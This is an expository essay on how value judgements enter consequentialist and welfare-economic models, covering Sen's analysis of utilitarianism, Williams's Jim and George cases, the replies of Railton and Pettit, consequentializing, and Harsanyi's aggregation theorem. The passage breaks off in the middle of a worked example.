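# Hidden value commitments in consequentialist models, and whether simple models replace human values

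## How a consequentialist model works and where value judgements enter it

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They held that the right act is the one that produces the largest total of pleasure minus pain, counting everybody. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its effects on people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists laws, policies, character traits and moral codes among the other things one can judge by their results.

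Economists, health planners and software designers turn this idea into models. They list the options, estimate what each would lead to, put a number on every result and recommend the option with the highest number. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the choice as a formula. For each action a, take every consequence c that might follow, multiply its value v(c) by its probability p(c | a), and add up the products:

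best action = the a that maximises Σ p(c | a) × v(c)

The probabilities in a consequentialist model are matters of fact, at least in principle, but data cannot supply the values. Card and Smith use consequentialism to criticise other people's work, yet they still conclude that advocating one notion of value as the correct one is "fundamentally a political act". Much of the argument over consequentialist models is about who is doing this and whether anyone notices.

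### Sen's three parts

Utilitarianism is much narrower than consequentialism, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The economist Amartya Sen divides utilitarianism into three claims, which he and Williams set out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). The first, consequentialism, is that we should choose actions by the states of affairs they bring about. The second, welfarism, is that only people's welfare makes a state of affairs good or bad. The third, sum-ranking, is that we should assess everyone's welfare by adding it up. A consequentialist can reject welfarism, for example by counting a ruined forest as bad in itself, or accept welfarism but reject sum-ranking, for example by considering only the welfare of the person who has least of it.

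Each claim discards information. In a society of n people, welfarism reduces everything about them to n numbers, their utilities. (Utility here is a number for how well off someone is. Economists also use the word for how strongly someone prefers something, which can be a different quantity.) Sum-ranking adds the n numbers into one total, which doesn't show who has what or how far apart they are. Consequentialism then judges actions and institutions by the states of affairs they produce, so once the total is known, who did what to whom doesn't matter. Sen and Williams compare the people in such a calculation to petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption.

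But Sen and Williams also point out that any moral principle excludes some information. A flat rule against lying, for example, ignores how much good a particular lie would do. Critics of utilitarianism therefore have to show that it excludes the wrong information, which takes more argument than showing that it excludes a lot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides classic utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims, including that actual rather than expected results matter and that benefits to one person count the same as similar benefits to another. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so an objection can defeat one claim and still leave a workable form of consequentialism. This is one reason the debate has gone on so long.

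### What a modeller has to decide

Knowing that a model is consequentialist reveals very little about what it counts. A theory on which acts are right if they increase the number of goats in Texas would qualify, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. So somebody must decide what counts as an outcome. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues for a broad definition. Cost-benefit analysis compares a project's total benefits with its total costs, usually in money, and Sen sees no reason why it should ignore rights. If a government jails dissidents, the violation of their rights is one of the results. He makes a similar point about freedom. A person who fasts may be as hungry as a person who starves, but the one who fasts could have eaten, and an analyst who records only the hunger misses this difference.

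Outcomes can be defined so broadly that the label "consequentialist" excludes almost nothing, and some philosophers think every plausible moral theory could then qualify. Working models have the opposite problem of defining outcomes too narrowly, because their authors need outcomes they can measure. Sen criticizes mainstream cost-benefit analysis for leaving out rights and freedoms, even though its basic framework has room for them.

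The modeller must separately decide whose welfare counts, which could be that of citizens, all people now alive, future people, or every creature that can suffer. Comparing populations of different sizes requires a further value judgement, such as whether to use total or average welfare. If a fourth person with a welfare of 2 joins three people with a welfare of 10 each, the total rises from 30 to 32 but the average falls from 10 to 8. The modeller cannot determine from the facts alone which figure should count.

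Then someone has to measure welfare. Bentham meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Later utilitarians preferred the satisfaction of desires, and many economists infer utility from what people choose. Sen and Williams describe two devices that make such measures workable. "Reduction" treats interests, ideals, aspirations and desires as preferences that differ only in strength. "Idealisation" corrects the preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, wanted to count what people would prefer if they had full information and reasoned with the greatest care. He also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, on the ground that morality rests on goodwill towards others. That is a moral view, and it enters the model before anyone adds up welfare.

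Money is a popular measure because what people will pay reveals something about their preferences. Sen points out that this method gives every dollar the same weight, however rich or poor its owner. If a planner must route a noisy road past one of two houses, and the richer household would pay $500 to avoid it and the poorer one $50, the road goes past the poorer house, even if the noise would be just as miserable for both. Sen also cites a survey finding that people would pay, on average, about as much to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. He is reluctant to call this irrational without knowing what the respondents thought they were paying for, which seems right, but a model that multiplies a price per bird by the number of birds doesn't take that into account.

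Results also arrive at different times. Card and Smith describe the usual way to weigh them, a discount factor between 0 and 1. The modeller multiplies a result's value by this factor once for each period of delay, so a factor of 1 counts all times equally and a factor of 0 counts only the immediate result. Card and Smith find that a factor of 0 is implicit in statistical tests researchers have proposed for whether lending software treats groups fairly, such as whether it approves the same share of older and younger applicants. These tests measure only the decision itself, and only for the applicants. The software would get the same test result whether a loan paid for an education or led to financial ruin. Card and Smith allow that the inventors of the tests may have hoped for wider benefits, but the tests don't measure them.

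A consequentialist model also needs a rule for handling risk. Suppose one policy gives a person 10 for certain and another gives an even chance of 0 or 21. The formula at the start of this section selects the gamble because its expected value is 10.5. Someone could accept this arithmetic and still prefer the certain 10 to avoid risking the 0. Weighting outcomes by probability is a rule about how to treat risk, and Sen notes that it rests on demanding assumptions that need their own defence.

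### One set of numbers, several rules

The model must still combine different people's utilities into one score for the whole outcome, using a formula called a welfare function. Utilitarians add the utilities, and Harsanyi had a theorem meant to show that a fair observer must do the same. Other formulas exist, and the choice of formula can change which policy scores higher. For example, three people might have utilities of (10, 10, 10) under policy A and (25, 5, 4) under policy B.

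| Welfare function | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 34 | B |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 10 | 4 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 9.49 | 9.24 | A |
| Product | 1,000 | 500 | A |

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, warns against crediting the worst-off rule to the philosopher John Rawls, as readers often do, because Rawls compared people by "social primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, and not by utility. A refined version of the rule, "leximin", breaks a tie between the worst-off people by comparing the second worst-off, and so on upward. The mathematician John Nash used multiplication in his theory of bargaining.

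The square roots represent the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) introduced. On this view, benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the score, while going from 24 to 25 adds only 0.10. The view does not treat inequality as bad in itself. Parfit thought this an advantage, because anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must admit that a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some are doing well.

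The square root is only one option, since any power between 0 and 1 gives priority to the worse off. A power of 1 is plain addition, which favours B. As the power falls, B leads until about 0.65, where A overtakes it. Two analysts could therefore both accept the priority view, agree on all the data, choose powers of 0.7 and 0.6, and recommend opposite policies. The seemingly technical choice of where the welfare scale starts can also reverse the result. If a lower starting point adds 10 to every utility, the sum still favours B and the worst-off rule still favours A, but the square roots now total 13.42 for A and 13.53 for B, so the square-root rule now favours B instead of A.

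Value judgements also enter through welfare weights, the numbers that multiply each person's or region's utility in the welfare function. Choosing equal weights is a value judgement too. Moving from A to B raises the first person's utility by 15 and lowers the other two's combined utility by 11. If the first person's weight is less than 11/15 (about 0.73) of the weight given to each of the others, the weighted sum favours A.

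The formula also doesn't show whether the square roots express a moral judgement or a factual belief. If the original figures are utilities, taking roots expresses a moral judgement about priority. If the figures are incomes, the roots might instead express a factual belief that extra money does less for people who already have plenty, and adding the roots would be ordinary utilitarianism.

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a family with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. Moving to the city would leave the healthy child at 20 and the other at 10, and moving to the suburb would leave them at 25 and 9. Nagel thought that the handicapped child's smaller gain had the more urgent claim. The worst-off rule also favours the city, but the sum of the square roots is higher for the suburb (8.00) than for the city (7.63). Parfit warns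 that such figures "misleadingly suggest precision". He meant them to show only that the move matters much more to the healthy child, and that the other child is much worse off either way, so they are too imprecise to establish that Nagel needs a much steeper priority for the worse off.

None of this makes adding utilities look worse than the alternatives. The best case against it is an example of Sen's in which one person, because of a disability, gets half as much utility from any given income as another. Suppose the second person's utility is the square root of income, the first person's is half that, and they divide an income of 100. Total utility is greatest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other gets 80. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off person reverses these shares. Sen notes that disability need not work like this, since a disabled person may well gain more from an extra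 dollar than anyone else. But when it does, he argues, a utilitarian gives less income to the person who already gets less utility from it. A utilitarian can answer that the worst-off rule lowers total utility by a fifth, from about 11.18 to 8.94. Sen and the utilitarian can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about its purpose.

A modeller who cannot settle on one welfare function can still rank some policies. For example, a policy C with utilities (9, 9, 3) would come last under every rule in the table. Sen recommends this kind of partial ranking, and illustrates it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not establish which was better, even though either would have done. He thinks that demanding a complete ranking leads analysts to invent precise weights or to drop whatever they cannot weigh precisely, including a project's harm to people.

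### Optimum and equilibrium

The optimum is the option that scores highest on a stated welfare function. Policy B is the optimum under the sum, and policy A under the worst-off rule, so the word means little without a named function. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. It requires no welfare function and need not be good for anyone.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. Two fishing crews sharing a lake can face the same problem. If both limit their catch, each gets 3. If both fish freely, they deplete the stock and each gets 1. If only one fishes freely, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A crew that fishes freely therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other fishes freely. Since each crew gets more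 by fishing freely whatever the other does, the only equilibrium is the one in which they get 1 each. That outcome ranks below mutual restraint under the sum, the worst-off rule and the square roots.

An equilibrium is where self-interested behaviour would settle. Calling that result fair or right takes a further judgement. Equilibrium models do help with designing rules. If each crew is fined 2 for fishing freely, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other crew does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), so restraint becomes the equilibrium. This assumes that the fine changes the payoffs but not the crews' attitude to overfishing.

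### Three objections and the standing defence

Critics of consequentialist models tend to combine several complaints that need different evidence. A hidden value commitment is a moral judgement that someone has built into a model's formula, measure or data without presenting it as one. To establish it, a critic should hold the facts fixed, change the suspect element within reasonable limits, and show that the recommendation changes. The critic also has to show that the people relying on the model thought that element was a technical matter. For example, an analyst who states the power 0.6 on the first page and defends it has made a value commitment openly.

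The omission objection is that a model leaves out something people value. Evidence for it would be two cases that the model scores the same but people judge differently, even after reflection. Sen and Williams give a small example. Mr A would rather not read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. Measured by strength, his wish about her reading counts for more, but most people would say that his own reading is his business and hers is not. The modeller can reply by enlarging the model, perhaps by counting interference with someone's reading as a bad outcome. The objection is therefore strongest where no such repair works, or where the repair needs a measurement that nobody can make.

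The replacement objection is that people or institutions come to treat a model's solution as if it were what they value. This is a claim about behaviour, so neither a thought experiment nor a flaw in a formula can establish it. A critic would need to observe people over time and find that they pursue the model's score even where it clearly no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, ideally comparing them with a similar group who never adopted the score. Sen and Williams give a reason to expect something like this. Utilitarian policy needs information about what people want, only institutions can collect it at the scale required, and those institutions will "themselves form and alter preferences". This explains how replacement could happen but doesn't show that it has. Preferences also change for good reasons, as when people learn more about their options, so a critic must show that the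 model displaced a value rather than merely informed it.

Defenders of such models argue that a model has to simplify, because a formula that kept every fact about every person would not help anyone choose. In their view, critics need to show that the missing facts would have changed the choice. They add that judgement without a model also contains values. A committee that discusses a dam and then votes has traded homes against irrigation water, even if no member could say at what rate.

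Sen criticizes mainstream practice but accepts much of this. His first principle of cost-benefit analysis is explicit valuation, the demand that decision-makers spell out their reasons. He thinks it helps to stop officials from pushing through decisions that the public would reject if it saw the grounds. His example is the Narmada Dam in India, a project to bring water to a great many people that would flood the homes of many others. The government based its decision on a cost-benefit analysis. Opponents pointed to human costs that the analysis had ignored or undercounted, so they too were arguing in terms of costs. Sen also accepts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that explicitness can make agreement harder, because people can sometimes agree on a policy only if nobody asks them to agree on why.

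The defence also depends on how people handle the weights. People can examine a formula's assumptions only if they can read it and are free to alter it, and even then they can easily miss the zero point of a welfare scale. Sen argues that analysts should treat their weights as provisional, check the resulting ranking, and go back to revise the weights if the ranking seems wrong. He says mainstream applications go "relentlessly in one direction only".

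## Jim and George: Bernard Williams on what counting outcomes misses

Bernard Williams (1929–2003) did much to make the omission objection influential. He later co-wrote, with Sen, the passage comparing people to petrol tanks. Williams thought ethical life was "too untidy" for any systematic moral theory, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, and utilitarianism was his main target. In 1973 he and J. J. C. Smart published *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, in which Smart defended the theory and Williams attacked it, partly with two thought experiments that philosophers still argue about.

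### The two cases

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His poor health limits the work he could do. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

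Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes into the central square of a small town. Twenty captives are tied against a wall, facing armed men. The captain explains that they are a random group of inhabitants, whom his men are about to kill to discourage protests against the government. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no hope of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

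A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thinks this is wrong about George and "probably right" about Jim. In both cases he objects that a utilitarian must find the answer obvious, because for a utilitarian comparing the outcomes settles the matter. Williams thinks that even when this comparison gives the right answer, it leaves out the idea, which would occur to many people in either situation, that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, rather than for what other people do.

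### Why Williams speaks of an attack on integrity

Williams begins with what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they cause. It follows from consequentialism because a consequentialist cares how an outcome comes about only if that makes the outcome better or worse. Twenty people die if Jim refuses and one dies if he accepts, and it doesn't matter to this comparison that the twenty would die through Pedro's decision. Jim would be as responsible for those deaths as for the one he would cause by accepting. Williams sees this as impartiality taken to an extreme. Many moral views hold that it makes no difference whether a benefit goes to me or to somebody else, and the consequentialist adds that it makes no difference which of us produces it.

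Williams accepts that Jim would bear some responsibility if he refused. The relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have made them happen, because Pedro and the captain have intentions of their own, and a captain who said "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Williams bases this argument on whose project the killing is, rather than on the distinction between acting and failing to act, which he thinks is too unclear to rely on much in hard cases.

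Williams uses "project" to mean almost anything a person is trying to do or bring about. The utilitarian has one overarching project, to produce the best outcomes, but it would be empty if nobody wanted anything else, because there would be no other desires to satisfy. Some of these other projects are matters of taste. Others, which Williams calls commitments, are what a person's life is about, such as a cause, a career or another person. He suggests that people with commitments may well be happier than people without them, which would give a utilitarian good reason to want people to have commitments.

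When a utilitarian decides what to do, his own commitments count only as "one lot among others". George must add up all the satisfactions he can affect, including his own opposition to chemical warfare, and choose the action with the highest total. That total depends on what other people want, so George could perhaps refuse the job if the rival chemist were lazy, but he has to take it because the rival is zealous. Williams thinks it absurd to demand that a man give up something he has built his life around because other people's projects make the total higher if he does. The demand cuts George off from the convictions he acts on, and is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

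A utilitarian could reply that this damage counts too, since betraying his principles would make George miserable. Williams answers that if taking the job is best before anyone counts George's guilt, a utilitarian must regard the guilt as a mistake and as something to discourage. Jim's guilt would in any case be tiny compared with nineteen lives. Williams also argues that a consistent utilitarian should give such feelings no weight. He imagines a small, harmless minority whom a prejudiced majority can't bear to see. If all discomfort counts, a utilitarian may have to favour removing the minority. The utilitarian can avoid this by ignoring discomfort that rests on views he considers irrational, but then he must ignore George's guilt too.

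This dilemma is weaker than Williams suggests, because Harsanyi's rule, which removes only hostile preferences, would exclude the majority's disgust and keep George's guilt. But the repair still fails. George objects to the job because he thinks the work is wrong, not because it would make him feel bad, so an analyst who records his objection as discomfort misrepresents it.

The argument is less helpful to someone who has to decide. Williams says that a well-grounded decision in Jim's case would start with trying to understand one's reactions, rather than simply discounting them or adding them to the total. He asks why the difference between killing and letting someone else kill seems to matter less for Jim than for George, and leaves the question open. A utilitarian can answer that nineteen lives are worth more than a modest delay in weapons research. If that is the explanation, integrity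 can be weighed against outcomes, and Williams has shown only that utilitarians give it too little weight.

### Friends, and the separateness of persons

A similar worry arises about the people we love. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Peter Railton (1984) describes John, who seems a model husband. When a friend remarks on how well he looks after his wife, Anne, John replies that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. He is also fond of her, he says, and gets a lot of satisfaction out of it. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because she had hoped he did it for her sake, and in explaining himself John thinks of her mainly as the person he is best placed to help.

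Railton calls this alienation, meaning roughly an estrangement that involves some loss. In *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, Baker and Maguire use the word for whatever keeps a person from taking part properly in an ideal such as friendship, and they argue that accepting a moral theory can have this effect. They consider some easy replies. A consequentialist can say that the benefit to a friend is part of what makes helping her right, so it can properly be part of his motive. He may also have reason to help friends more often than strangers, since he can be surer of what will do them good. But this rule puts a stranger first whenever the evidence about the stranger is slightly better, and a friend could reasonably hope for more.

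Some alienation is useful. Railton points out that an overprotective spouse, or a parent who favours one child, would do better with a little distance. People also often take on their deepest commitments in youth, from their family, class or culture, and he observes that they lose autonomy if they never question them. This is a fair correction to Williams, since George may have picked up his opposition to weapons research without much thought. George therefore has a reason to examine the commitment, but it doesn't follow that he must weigh it equally with what everybody else wants.

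John Rawls made a related charge in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously that people are separate. If I go through the hour of pain and you are spared the toothache, total wellbeing has improved but nobody has compensated me.

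Rawls asks who receives the benefits and harms, while Williams asks who produces them. Jim's case separates the two questions. No captive is worse off if Jim accepts, since the one he shoots would have died anyway, so whatever makes the shooting hard has to do with Jim being the one who shoots. Rawls's charge applies to the square-root rule as well as to plain addition, because under either rule gains to enough other people can outweigh one person's ruin. Utilitarians can reply that a lifeguard who saves five swimmers instead of one has counted people without mistaking them for a single person. This seems right, but it doesn't justify letting many small gains outweigh one person's severe loss. Harsanyi's theorem was meant to provide that kind of justification.

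An offer of compensation can fail to make up for a loss. Williams imagines a landowner who will lose an avenue of lime trees to a motorway. Asked how much he wants for them, he says a penny, because nothing could make up for the loss. An analyst who took his answer at face value would value the trees at a penny.

### Railton's reply: a standard of rightness need not be a way of thinking

Railton answers the charge of alienation by separating two views. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should decide by working out which available act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person comes to choose it. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts the objective standard and adopts whatever habits of thought serve it best, which often won't involve calculation. Railton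 compares this person to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. On a professional's advice, the player learns to care about the game itself and plays better. He still wants to win, and would have dropped the new attitude if it hadn't worked.

Juan is Railton's improved version of John. He says he does so much for his wife, Linda, because he loves her, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When asked about needier people he could help, he says the world is better when people can have marriages like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need. Juan acts out of love, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

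Other utilitarians have made similar proposals. R. M. Hare distinguished an everyday level of moral thinking, at which people follow ordinary rules, from a critical level, at which they choose those rules and settle conflicts between them. More recent defenders speak of "prudent" utilitarians, who still aim at the best outcome but distrust any quick calculation that favours violating somebody's rights, because such calculations are so often wrong. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, adds a different strategy, in which a utilitarian's concern for the general good already includes direct concern for particular people. John would then care about Anne for her own sake, though presumably he would owe her no more concern than he owes anyone else.

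Williams had expected a retreat of this kind. He argued that if calculating has bad results, utilitarians will have to recommend less and less of it, until they ask only that people think in whatever way is best, and "utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene". Railton replies by imagining a demon who punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to wipe consequentialism from human memory, but this wouldn't make their theory false, because a theory can be true even if believing it has bad results.

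This is hard to fault as logic, but Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that it misplaces the problem. They trace the alienation to the condition that governs the relationship, which remains even when the consequentialist's motives are warm. Railton's defence is that most real commitments are conditional, and that "contingency is not expendability". A friend who would leave you if you became cruel is still a friend, but it matters what the condition is. If Juan left Linda because he could do slightly more good elsewhere, he would not be responding to her, as he would be if he left because she had become cruel.

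Railton's consequentialist can guard against the second kind of departure by cultivating a loyalty strong enough to resist small gains. But when he passes up such a gain out of loyalty, he has to believe he is acting wrongly, because Railton doesn't let good dispositions change the standard for acts. Likewise, it might be best for George to be someone who refuses weapons work, but if he refuses, he still does the wrong thing, even though he acts from an excellent disposition. Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong here. Railton has shown how a consequentialist could have George's character, but his account doesn't give George the reason for refusing that George thinks he has.

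The reply is also less useful to a government than to a husband. A planner builds a model to make choices with it, and has little use for a standard that officials do better not to consult. The planner could use the standard to pick rules for others to follow, but Williams warns that a utilitarian elite governing people who don't think as it does would have to manipulate them. Railton answers that any psychologically possible way of making decisions could lead to abuse in some circumstances, and that insisting people must always be able to teach a true moral theory openly begs the question. Even if he is right about moral theories, formal models are usually defended on the grounds that they make their assumptions visible, and a government that hides its formula can't use that defence.

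### Pettit's reply: a longer list of goods

Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, also treats consequentialism as a standard, but he puts much of the blame on the utilitarian theory of value. Some goods exist only if the person who provides them has the right motive. If someone helps you because they want your favour, or out of general benevolence, you get help but not friendship. Pettit argues the same of love, respect, honesty and fidelity to promises. A consequentialist can value all of these, provided that each good counts the same no matter who enjoys it. The most reliable way for me to promote friendship in the world is then to be a good friend to my friends. A utilitarian who values only pleasure can't make this argument, because an act can produce the same pleasure whatever its motive.

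Pettit still has to explain how someone absorbed in a friend's troubles can also be guided by the general good. His answer is "virtual" control. A guard can read a book all day and still control a door, as long as he would hear anyone who tried it and get up to stop them. Similarly, people can help their friends without calculating, as long as they stay alert for warning signs. They can simply agree to help a friend move to a new apartment, but they should stop and think if the friend wants help moving a dead body.

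This is a better account of ordinary decency than John's, and it answers much of the complaint about motives. It is less successful against Williams's argument about integrity. If we count it as good that people live by their convictions, and George's taking the job would save two other chemists from betraying theirs, then he should take it because total integrity would rise. His convictions are again weighed as one set among others. Pettit faces a similar question about friendship, since a person might promote more of it by relieving the poverty that keeps others from having friends. He says that such methods are less sure to work and that they add to personal friendship without replacing it. That is an empirical claim, and someone with one free evening may still have to choose between relieving poverty and seeing a friend.

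The longer list of values also makes the model less precise. Pettit expects that with many values, some options will be neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equal. He is surely right, but then the modeller can't give every option a single score, and would also have to measure people's motives. In practice analysts are likely to measure what they can, on the principle that a partial measurement is better than none. Williams thinks this principle rests on an illusion. He argues that what can be measured gains prestige and takes up too large a part in the decision, while everything else gets even less attention, so a partial measurement may distort the decision as well as leave things out. This is an early form of the replacement objection, which Williams offers as a general observation, without evidence from any particular institution.

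### Rewriting duties as outcomes

The most ambitious reply is to accommodate the objection within consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to "consequentialize" a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the top-ranked one gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original theory. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2017) gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes an instruction that each person assign infinite disvalue to his or her own lies. People who do this usually hope to avoid utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts while keeping what is attractive about consequentialism, which Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* describes as the idea of ranking the worlds a person could bring about and telling her to choose the highest.

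Jim's case shows how easy the rewriting is. Let w be the number of killings by other people that Jim should count as equal to one killing by himself. Shooting then counts as w killings and refusing counts as 20, so he should refuse if w is greater than 20. A utilitarian sets w at 1. Someone who thinks killing is always forbidden sets it at infinity. Williams tentatively concludes that Jim should shoot, which fits any value below 20.

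The instruction to choose the best outcome doesn't specify w. To set it, Jim has to decide how killing one person compares with letting Pedro kill twenty, which is the question he began with. Once he has chosen a number, it constrains him. If he refuses to shoot because w is 25, he must shoot when there are thirty captives. But this only requires him to be consistent, and people with very different moral views can do that.

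If every moral theory could be rewritten like this, "do what is best" would mean no more than "do what is right". Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that, in any choice, the right options are the ones that rank highest. He then proves that a theory passes this test only if it meets three conditions:

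- **The ranking is the same for everyone.** Suppose that each of us must avoid violating rights, even to prevent more violations by others. In one world I violate a right and you don't, and in another you do and I don't. I ought to choose the second world and you ought to choose the first, so no shared ranking fits.
- **Some option is always permissible.** A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights fails this condition if a person can face a choice in which every option violates one.
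- **A defeated option stays defeated.** If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second must be wrong in every choice that includes the first. Take a theory that permits anything at least 80% as good as the best. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, it permits 100 and forbids 80. Replace the 120 with 60, and it permits 80 even though 100 is still available.

Brown welcomes these limits because they show that consequentialism has some content. He is most confident that consequentialism is right to rule out situations in which a person can't avoid acting wrongly. He is less sure that it is right to rule out duties that differ from person to person, which are the ones that matter for Williams. If Jim's w is 25, for example, Jim should prefer Pedro killing twenty people to killing one himself, but Pedro, if he had the same duty, should prefer that Jim kill the one.

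Many consequentializers respond by giving each person a separate ranking. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize. Pettit also rejects the move, and Baker and Maguire object that some versions of it abandon the key consequentialist idea, that what people ought to do depends on value that is the same from everyone's point of view. But if consequentialists keep one shared ranking, they exclude the kind of duty Williams had in mind. Giving each person a separate ranking can reproduce that duty, but only after somebody has decided how strong it is and written it into the ranking.

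Schroeder grants, for the sake of argument, that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. He thinks the consequentializers' arguments fail anyway, and that their failure matters for economics, decision theory and other fields that sometimes use a consequentialist structure to represent theories that aren't consequentialist. One reason for doubt is that two theories can agree on every act and disagree about why it is right. Brown compares the consequentializer to a painter who is hired to paint a red house blue and builds a blue copy instead. He suggests that the consequentializer can avoid this objection by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximize, but then nobody can work out what to do by first finding out which outcome is best. Anne could tell apart a person who refuses to lie because the listener is owed the truth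 and one who refuses because her own lies carry an infinite penalty, even though both would say the same things to their friends.

The rewriting may still help a planner keep track of duties. A formula that picks the highest score will avoid options that break a duty if someone enters a large enough penalty for breaking it. The moral judgment is then made entirely in setting the size of the penalty, and an official who is told only that the formula found the best option may think that the judgment came from the arithmetic.

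## Harsanyi's theorem: a proof that a fair observer must add up utilities

The classical utilitarians argued that everyone's welfare matters but took for granted that it should be added up, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). John Harsanyi published an argument for adding in 1955. His premises concern how people, and an observer who judges on everyone's behalf, should rank risky options, and none of them mentions adding. He proved that if the premises hold, the observer must rank the options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

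### The premises

A prospect, in this argument, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Each person in a fixed group ranks prospects by how good they would be for him or her, and the observer ranks them by how good they would be overall. Harsanyi assumed that:

1. each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory;
2. the observer's ranking satisfies them too;
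3. whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer.

He concluded that there is a weight for each person such that the observer ranks prospects by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where u₁ is the first person's utility, and so on. Utility here means a number that represents how someone ranks prospects. Whether it also measures how well off the person is turns out to be the most disputed question about the theorem.

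Expected utility theory has four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both A and B doesn't change which is better. If you prefer tea to coffee, for example, you should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

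These axioms already exclude some moral views when applied to the observer. Sen's partial rankings violate completeness because they leave some pairs of policies unranked. Continuity rules out the view that a lie is so much worse than any ordinary loss that even the smallest risk of a lie is never worth taking.

The third premise is a form of the Pareto principle, the requirement that a moral ranking respect unanimity. Harsanyi's 1955 version allows negative weights, so an observer who thought the world better whenever Bob was worse off could satisfy it. The stronger version, which most writers now use, adds that a prospect is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This makes every weight positive, but Bob's weight can still be a thousandth of Ann's. The observer in the theorem is therefore consistent and responsive to people's interests, but need not be fair to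 them.

### Why the sum follows

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to turn a ranking that satisfies the axioms into numbers. If Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least of all the fruit on offer, we can give the banana a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. To find her utility for an apple, we offer her a gamble between a banana and a coconut, and vary the chance of the banana until she is indifferent between the gamble and the apple. If that happens at a 60% chance, the apple has a utility of 0.6. The axioms guarantee that such a chance exists, and that the utility of any prospect is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

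Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the same fruit to show where the sum comes from. Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and his utility for a strawberry is 0.5. On the observer's scale, a banana each scores 1 and a coconut each scores 0. The task is to find the score x for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
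| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

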